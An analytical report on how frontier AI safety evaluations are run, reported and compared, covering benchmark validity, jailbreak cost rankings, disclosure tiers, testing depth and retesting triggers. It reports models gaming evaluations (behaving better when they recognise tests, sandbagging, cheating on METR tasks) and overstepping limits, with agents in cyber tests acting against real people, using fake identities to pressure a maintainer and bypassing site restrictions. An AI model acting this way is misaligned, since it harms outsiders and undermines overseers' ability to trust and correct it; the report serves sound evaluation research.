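In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. "Harmlessness", a common target of safety tests, is one of the contested concepts. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks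 used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can mistake chance variation for a real difference. If Heron scores 60% and Kestrel 64% on a test with 322 questions, and the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Kestrel's lead runs from about −3.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

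These findings describe academic benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, most of which did not test dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also had some trouble applying their own categories consistently. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, developers use academic benchmarks in their safety reports, so the weaknesses affect those reports too.

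Even a good benchmark may not last. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years are "saturated in months". Agreement on terms can therefore last much longer than agreement on a benchmark, which needs frequent renewal.

Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If Heron recognises a test and behaves better as a result, but Kestrel doesn't recognise it, comparing their results will be misleading even if the questions and procedures are identical.

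### When OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged tests

The 2025 exercise is a useful check on whether shared vocabulary makes results comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic did much more than agree on terms. Each also relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could run its tests. This let OpenAI compare Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own models on the same questions.

The companies tested for different things. OpenAI examined how models handle conflicting instructions, resist jailbreaks, invent facts and scheme. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists Anthropic's topics as sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for human misuse, and the ability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight. Anthropic hoped the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic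 and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

OpenAI warned that its results weren't exact, "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and its jailbreak test shows why. OpenAI disguised each of 60 prohibited questions in about 20 ways and had an automatic grader score the answers. The Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After staff read many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap came from grader errors.

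The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked answers that declined more subtly as failures. In one prompt, a supposed landlord asked for polite excuses for turning away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader failed it. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. The correction favoured a competitor, which makes OpenAI's account of it more believable.

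A test of how models handle conflicting instructions had the opposite bias. It used conversations that human red-teamers had written while looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which OpenAI then replayed to Claude. The Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the attacks might have missed Claude's weaknesses.

On the test for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Which company's models did better depends on how bad it is to give no answer compared with a false one, and a shared definition of "hallucination" wouldn't settle that. Claude also resisted some jailbreaks in languages with little training data, apparently because it didn't understand the request. That counts as resistance in the score, but this resistance would disappear as the model's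 language skills improved.

OpenAI discovered these problems because it could read the answers and knew where the prompts came from. Someone who saw only the scores would have missed all of them. OpenAI suggested further standardising the software for running such tests, which is an agreement on procedure.

### Common tests from outside the companies

Other organisations have produced comparable results by running the same test on many models. MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, measured how much worse AI systems perform on safety when someone tries to jailbreak them. All 39 models in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark scored worse under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings. The consortium calls this difference the "Resilience Gap" and wants its benchmarks to provide a "common language of evaluation".

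In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI ranked the safeguards of four models, after complaining that companies had described their safeguards "in their own terms". It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to find one that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject tested, and that finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

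The figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software and makes little effort. Doing well is therefore only a minimum standard, since a skilled attacker might still get past the model's safeguards. The figures also measure only how hard it is to get past those safeguards. Google DeepMind had judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not give attackers significant help with chemical and biological weapons. If that is right, an easy jailbreak in those subjects matters less for Gemini than for a more capable model.

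MLCommons and FAR.AI didn't have to wait for developers to agree on terms, and they don't share a definition with each other. MLCommons follows a draft international standard in which jailbreaking means a user's instructions get a system to do something its developers didn't intend. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak "universal" based on its success rate, while Anthropic used the word during the Fable 5 dispute for one that unlocks a wide range of behaviour. Scores are comparable within each test, because one organisation applied one method to every model, but not between tests.

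This approach works best for safeguard evaluations, because outsiders can test a public product. A maximal capability evaluation usually needs a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide unless the weights are public. For those results, readers depend on what the developer reports.

### What the Forum would publish and withhold

The Forum's advice on disclosure tries to balance openness against the risk of helping an attacker. Its March 2025 brief on biology evaluations divides information into three tiers:

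| Tier | Who should have the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, participants' backgrounds, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how evaluators enhanced the model's abilities |
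| 3 | The developer and a few others who need it to make decisions | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

The Frontier Model Forum gives two main reasons for secrecy. The first is information hazards, which are details that would help someone do harm, such as the step at which a model gives especially good advice. The second is attention hazards, which arise when a report alerts people to a dangerous possibility they hadn't considered. Some of the information is also commercially sensitive.

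In its 2024 advice on best practices, the Frontier Model Forum said that published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Developers could also deliberately prepare a model for a test they know in detail. As a compromise, the Forum suggested publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest hidden. It acknowledged that people who can't examine an evaluation will find it harder to agree on what safeguards a model needs.

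The tiers make it harder to compare maximal capability evaluations. In the Heron and Kestrel example, the marking scheme would be public, but details of the tools and attempts would probably fall in Tier 2. Readers would see scores of 30% and 68% but couldn't tell why they differed.

Many of the Forum's experts wanted elicitation methods to be public, but there was "not sufficient consensus" to put them in Tier 1. The brief suggests that developers might instead disclose general principles, such as whether the model had tools, or the number of hours evaluators spent on elicitation. That would help, though the number of hours doesn't show how skilled the work was.

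A second difficulty is that the appropriate tier can depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can examine the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than its overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but it would leave the public with the least information about the most dangerous models. Government agencies and other developers in the trusted networks could still compare results if companies send them the details.

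### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, researchers proposed a more exact list of what a report should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Their standard applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- The relevance of the test to a threat, including an example question and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.
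- The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers.
- The exact model, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods.
- The model's scores, with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.
- The performance of human experts or another basis for comparison.
- The company's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreements about how to interpret the results.

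A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test, because the criteria cover only the reporting. STREAM is useful because a reader of such a report could see that the test was bad. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

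Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all worked on STREAM, then applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria counted. The results for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

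The missing information included the details that matter most for comparison. No report fully described its elicitation methods, and none stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. None gave an example question, although a Forum brief from March 2025, one to three and a half months before these reports came out, had recommended publishing one. The brief was preliminary and recent, but Forum members had agreed on this practice and then did not follow it.

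Other omissions were easy to fix. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini scored higher on three of six tests and plausibly matched the experts on the rest. The comparison was imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

These grades involve judgement, as ratings of jailbreaks do. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers graded independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. The companies could also object to the results. Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time.

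### What later reports disclose

By mid-2026, developers were giving more detail in some areas. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 stated the number of questions in several tests and how many people with PhDs had provided comparison scores. It also referred to numerical thresholds that OpenAI had set in advance. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 described tests on several versions of the model, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind described the changes it had made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests.

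The tests themselves still had little in common:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test, with images | 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test, as multiple choice |
| Other questions | Long virology tasks | Several sets, including 108 short-answer questions on laboratory protocols | LAB-Bench and open-ended questions |
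| Biological design | Predicting what sequences do and designing new ones | Protein binding and DNA design | None listed |
| Work with people | Red teaming by 11 experts | Outside tests and a reward programme for jailbreaks | Expert red teaming and early results from a laboratory trial |

All three companies used SecureBio's virology questions, but apparently in different forms. More disclosure has made it easier to see that the results aren't comparable. SecureBio has also published its own report on GPT-5.5, so readers no longer depend entirely on OpenAI's description.

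### The case for starting with words

A defender of the Forum could reply that it never promised more than a first step, and that nobody can standardise a procedure without first naming it. STREAM is good evidence for this. It covers benchmarks but not red teaming or uplift studies, so it had to distinguish these types of evaluation before setting its criteria, and it refers readers to the Forum's biology taxonomy for the distinctions. It also focuses on chemical and biological risks partly because companies seemed to agree more on thresholds there, and it cites the Forum's work to support this.

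The taxonomy also prevents the serious mistake of comparing a score measured before safeguards were added with one measured after. Without the labels, a company could test only the finished product and let readers assume that the underlying model was harmless.

But shared terms aren't strictly necessary for comparison, as FAR.AI's ranking shows, and they can mislead. If two companies both report a "maximal capability evaluation", a careful reader may assume that the tests are alike, instead of checking as they would if the names were different.

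In medicine, "controlled trial" is a standard term, yet researchers also adopted the CONSORT guidelines, which list what a trial report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues cite them as a model for AI. The Forum could do something similar on a smaller scale by requiring a few details with each of its terms. For a maximal capability evaluation, these might be the model version, its tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Heron's developer would then report "30%, no safeguards, no tools, one attempt, complete answers only". Those details would reveal very little to an attacker, but they would be enough to keep readers from comparing the score directly with Kestrel's 68%.

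## How deeply a model should be tested

Readers can see how thorough a test was if the report states the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, but they still have to judge whether it was thorough enough. The Forum's main guidance on this is a short passage in its April 2025 report on capability assessments.

### What depth consists of

A developer can make a test deeper in at least six ways:

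| Part of depth | What to record | What a shallow test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Hours and computation spent on prompts, tools and further training | Ability hidden by poor instructions or a missing tool |
| Computation per attempt | How much the model may read and write before it has to stop | Success on tasks that need a long chain of work |
| Number of attempts | How many different tasks, and how many runs of each | Rare failures and occasional successes |
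| Expert hours | Time that qualified people spend probing the model | Weaknesses that no one thought to write a test for |
| Model access | Which safeguards are off, and whether testers can train the model | What someone with stolen weights could do |
| Realism | How closely the task and its setting resemble a real attack | Obstacles, or sources of help, that exist only outside the test |

These aspects of testing depth don't combine into a single figure, because more of one seldom makes up for too little of another. If Heron refuses virology questions, a thousand automated attempts may reveal less about its knowledge of virology than an afternoon spent testing a version that answers them.

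Whether testers find a jailbreak can depend on how long they try. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but some take much longer to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request. Suppose one takes two hours and the other 80. A team that spends 20 hours on each will jailbreak only the easier one. It will have ranked the models correctly, but its failure to jailbreak the harder one shows only that 20 hours weren't enough.

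### Matching the effort to an adversary

The Frontier Model Forum's rule is that elicitation effort should match what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. Testers therefore have to estimate how much an adversary would invest and which techniques they could use. When a model fails a task, testers also have to work out why. The cause may be a bad prompt, which is easy to fix, or a limitation that some adversaries might get around in particular circumstances. Only a more fundamental limit in the model's ability is a real barrier to harm.

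The rule doesn't set how many hours or dollars testers should spend. A threat model may describe a novice with ordinary equipment but not how long the novice would keep trying. There is little data on that, and developers who agree on the threat model could still choose very different budgets.

Because techniques keep improving after a release, the Forum also advises leaving "buffer room" for better ones, or treating the result as valid for a limited time. It doesn't suggest how large the buffer should be. To calculate one, a developer would have to predict how much techniques will improve.

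### How many attempts are enough

The number of attempts is the only part of depth whose effect can be calculated exactly. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose Heron's safeguards hold in all 300 attempts. If the true failure rate were 1%, this result would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n attempts without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n.

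A failure rate just below the one per cent limit would still mean nearly 10,000 failures if users of a popular product made a million similar requests.

Rare failures are hard to find even in a large test. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368). For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts.

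All of this assumes that results are independent, which is often untrue when testers repeat the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each run of a mixed task, six runs of one task provide about as much information about the overall success rate as single runs of 1.4 different tasks.

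The effect on a safety claim can be large. If Heron's 300 trials were 30 questions asked ten times each, and its result on a given question never varied, the developer would effectively have 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10% instead of 1%. Testers can save money by concentrating repeat runs where results vary. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

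Independent trials can also be unrepresentative. The 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, but an attacker looks for unusual requests that work. Heron might refuse 300 plainly worded questions and answer all of them when someone adds a jailbreak.

The same formula shows how much the Forum's rule depends on the choice of adversary. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, each attempt costs $10, and the attacker can tell when one succeeds. Someone with $500 can make 50 attempts and has about a 5% chance of success. A group with $50,000 can make 5,000 attempts and has a more than 99% chance. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which of the two it chose as the "relevant adversary".

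### What more computation reveals

Evaluators usually limit computation by setting a budget of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what happens when the budget rises. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times. In half of the runs it learned whether its answers were right, and in all of them it could submit more than one answer. The average gains over the budgets that evaluators typically use were:

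| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

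The software gains look small partly because the typical budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. The medical result is more informative, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The mathematics figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models.

How a model uses its compute budget also affects its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten shorter runs using the same total compute solved 61% between them. On FrontierMath, the same change added only three points, and some of the newest models did worse. Further submissions within a run also raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks, but many later attempts differed little from earlier ones. When models received no feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five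 benchmarks ended because the model kept giving similar answers.

These scores count a task as solved if any submitted answer is right. That suits hacking, where an attacker can run the code to check it, better than virology questions, where a novice may not be able to tell which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

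Extra computation has made the clearest difference in computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern for seven models on two simulated networks, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no plateau.

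In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A developer that tested only up to 2 million would have reported a model that almost always fails. The success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If that trend continued, each further gain of that size would require doubling the tokens again, and reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens per attempt.

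The budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For cyber tasks at 80% reliability, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

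This finding complicates the Forum's suggestion that developers may be able to save effort when a model improves only slightly on the last one, by using earlier assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation. If newer models gain more from the same computation, an estimate based on an older model will be too low.

Most of the evidence for large gains comes from AISI, and the cyber studies share some data, so they don't independently confirm one another. METR (2026), by contrast, found no clear gain when it tested whether specialised software for coding agents would extend its time horizons, which it measures mainly on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Anthropic's Claude Code as in METR's simple general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 seemed to do slightly worse in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Raising the budget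 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

METR's estimates are imprecise, so it could have missed a modest gain. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) put the horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But the result fits AISI's earlier observation that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds on one software benchmark seemed to be shrinking by the end of 2025. In late 2024, those scaffolds had raised success on the benchmark by almost 40%. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

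Developers should therefore measure how much extra computation helps in each subject. AISI suggests that it helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. If so, a large token budget would matter more for Heron's hacking tests than for questions about a virus, which Heron can't grow to check its answers.

### When the model recognises the test

More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose Heron recognises 90% of test prompts and always behaves well when it does. Then only 30 of the developer's 300 clean trials measure its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If Heron recognises every prompt, even a million trials would not measure its ordinary behaviour. The developer doesn't know how many prompts the model recognises, because a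 model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Anthropic withheld some results for this reason in October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the report published with the model), which describes tests built on three extreme scenarios, one involving an attempted murder. In all three, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic assumed that it was aware of this even when it didn't say so, and wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations of that kind. Using many variants of the same three scenarios couldn't solve the problem.

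Such awareness can change behaviour. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally complied better with safety expectations once it suspected it was being tested, according to Upstox, which quotes Anthropic's report. Anthropic called the effect "moderate" and didn't think it was hiding important problems, because the company had improved its tests and also had evidence from inside the model and from pilot deployments.

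That second kind of evidence is important because behavioural tests can't establish their own reliability. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it. If that judgement relied only on tests of deception, it would be circular, because a model that deceives well could deliberately do badly on those tests.

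Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a particular problem for capability tests. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. The Frontier Model Forum advises closer testing when a model scores unexpectedly low, because the cause may be sandbagging or a fault in the test. Further training a version of the model on the task may also reveal ability it was holding back. Giving the model more tokens is a poor remedy, since it may sandbag however many it has.

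Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

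### What deep testing costs

Computation is often the cheapest part of testing. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, and never more than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Running 71 cyber tasks ten times each would cost about $7,100 at that average. Looking for rare failures costs more. At $10 per attempt, a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts costs about $30,000. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 attempts, the cost is about $3 million.

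Staff time is harder to buy than computing time. METR says that its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to choose a suitable scaffold, repair broken tasks, restart runs and review any that look like cheating. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model, so deeper work on one can leave another untested. For a developer, the same work delays a release or has to fit within a fixed testing window.

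Some tests have also affected people who had no part in them. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. To measure what the agents could really do, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

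Features that make a test deep contributed to the incident. The agents had wide access, few safeguards and a very hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs weren't independent. Ten in 122 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

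Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October, describes similar problems. Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, in ways no one had intended, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Not all of the cases came from tests, and Anthropic said they had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

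A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious.

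Running a test more times raises the chance of an accident as well as the chance of finding the failures testers are looking for. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming an outsider, a test with 1,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Developers can lower the risk per run. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

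However, containment can make a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It no longer allows this by default and is building finer controls. An agent that can't get its usual tools may score lower, so results from before and after the change may not be comparable.

### A common minimum or a depth for each model

The main argument for a common minimum is that a developer can make a model look safer by testing it less, even without bad faith, as when a deadline cuts testing short. With a minimum, outsiders could at least tell when a test was too shallow. Comparing models also requires testing them with similar amounts of computation, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing successive models over the same wide range.

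The UK AI Security Institute has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some cyber tests because it makes time horizons comparable across models. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often on these tasks that the institute can't calculate a horizon. But the institute acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. A regulator who treated the capped result as a maximum would badly underestimate the model.

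A single minimum would also suit some subjects poorly. Models reached a plateau on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, while all ten models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A test meant to rule out help for a lone novice also needs less effort than one meant to rule out help for a government. And a demanding minimum would waste scarce experts' time on weak models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, after an early screening, developers typically skip capability assessments for models they expect to remain well below the frontier.

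Tailoring avoids these problems but leaves the important choices to the developer, which picks the adversary, the budget and the margin for better techniques. If it makes those choices after seeing early scores, it can stop when the result is convenient. Writing the plan down beforehand would help. The Forum says some developers may choose to do this, but it warns that flaws in a test often appear only after testing begins.

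A common stopping rule is more promising than a common token budget. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score. If Heron's score rose from 30% to 30.5% after such an increase, its developer could stop, but if it rose to 42%, the developer would have to continue testing or label the result a lower bound. This rule adapts to the subject and the model, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed it if the scores at each budget are published. AISI is working on a similar idea, which it calls "minimum informative budgets".

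The rule can mislead, because a score can level off when the software cuts runs short or the model deliberately underperforms. It also covers only computation, so developers would still need to report expert hours, access and the test's realism separately.

Developers could make the adversary rule more useful by reporting how much each success costs. METR (2026) lists the spending needed to reach a fixed score as one of several ways to measure an agent's ability, and Irregular has proposed a related figure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 100 attempts at $10 each produced 25 successful attacks on a test network, each success would have cost $40. Readers could compare that with what a hobbyist, a criminal group or a government could spend, without accepting the developer's choice of adversary. If no attempt succeeded, the developer could report how much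 it had spent trying.

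## When and how often a model should be tested

A test result applies to one version of a model on one date. After the test, the developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools, and people outside the company may find better ways of using it. Developers therefore need rules for when to test again. The rules should be strict enough to catch dangerous changes, but not so strict that scarce experts spend their time on changes that don't matter.

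### Events that could trigger a test

No single event reliably signals that a model has become more dangerous. The table uses the hypothetical Heron to show what each possible trigger for testing would catch and miss.

| Trigger | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Heron's successor uses four times as much computation | A small model learns mainly from biological data and becomes very good at one dangerous task |
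| Jump on early indicators | Coding scores rise unexpectedly halfway through training | Heron improves only at virology, which the indicators don't cover |
| Elapsed time | Many small updates add up over six months | A large jump comes a week after the scheduled test |
| Change to the model or its tools | The developer connects Heron to protein design software | Customers connect Heron to such software themselves |
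| Internal use | Heron starts writing the company's own code months before release | Thieves copy Heron's weights before staff start using it |
| Public release | Millions of strangers, some of them malicious, are about to get access | Heron stays inside the company and acts there in ways no one intended |
| Better elicitation after release | New scaffolding doubles the success rate of an unchanged model | Attackers find a better technique and keep it secret |

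Training computation is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers with many separate research groups set a minimum number of FLOP, below which a model doesn't need capability assessments. They make an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mostly on biological sequences.

But models can also improve quickly for reasons other than computation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, Wu (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that METR found Anthropic's models may be improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the main cause was probably Anthropic's extensive use of AI in research,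 rather than faster growth in training computation. A testing rule based only on computation would miss much of that kind of progress.

Developers can run quick automated tests during training, known as early indicators, and an unusual departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to look more closely. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that no one can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world ability. Some developers are also trying tests that give partial credit. If a model improves from reaching stage three of a ten-stage simulated cyberattack to reaching stage seven, a pass-or-fail test records two failures, while a partial score shows the improvement.

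A developer that tests only before public release can miss a model its own staff already rely on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were heavily using Model 2, the more capable of the two, to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic described it as a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

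The gap between internal use and release may grow. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If a rule tied testing only to public release, a pause like this would also remove the reason to test.

The most important trigger for testing depends on the threat. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access, so a developer can test for it close to release. A model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could cause harm earlier. So could a model that would be especially dangerous in the hands of a sophisticated attacker, who might steal the weights during training.

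Better elicitation after release is the hardest retesting trigger to use, because it can happen without the developer changing anything. The developer can watch for new techniques, or it can assume that techniques improve steadily and retest after a fixed number of months, using elapsed time as a proxy for progress it can't observe directly.

### The brief that the Forum promised

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum promised a brief on testing frequency. By September 2026, it had since published ten other briefs and five technical reports, but not that one. The jailbreak framework that followed in November is about severity and doesn't set a testing schedule.

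In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said on its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page that future publications "may include" one on the timing and frequency of capability assessments. Members may find it harder to agree on testing frequency than on terminology, because a common testing interval could affect when they release their products.

The closest thing to the promised brief is a section of the April 2025 report on capability assessments. There, the Frontier Model Forum says how long assessments take but doesn't recommend how often to run them. Developers can finish a relative assessment within days. For a model near a threshold, a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, or longer if deeper investigation, more expert advice or a threat simulation is needed after the first results.

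These figures describe what developers were doing in early 2025. They don't establish how much time is enough, because a team with two weeks before a launch will plan a two-week assessment. The Forum says developers aim to give their testers sufficient time and that the schedule should leave room for surprises, but it sets no minimum. It also gives no duration for threat simulations, though participants in the trial with 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in the laboratory, not counting preparation and analysis.

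The Forum's advice on how early to test depends partly on the size of the expected improvement. A developer that improves its models in small, planned steps will face fewer surprises than one that makes large jumps. Before a large jump, testers may study possible threats and recommend extra monitoring or changes to the training data. If early indicators then rise sharply, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the training run.

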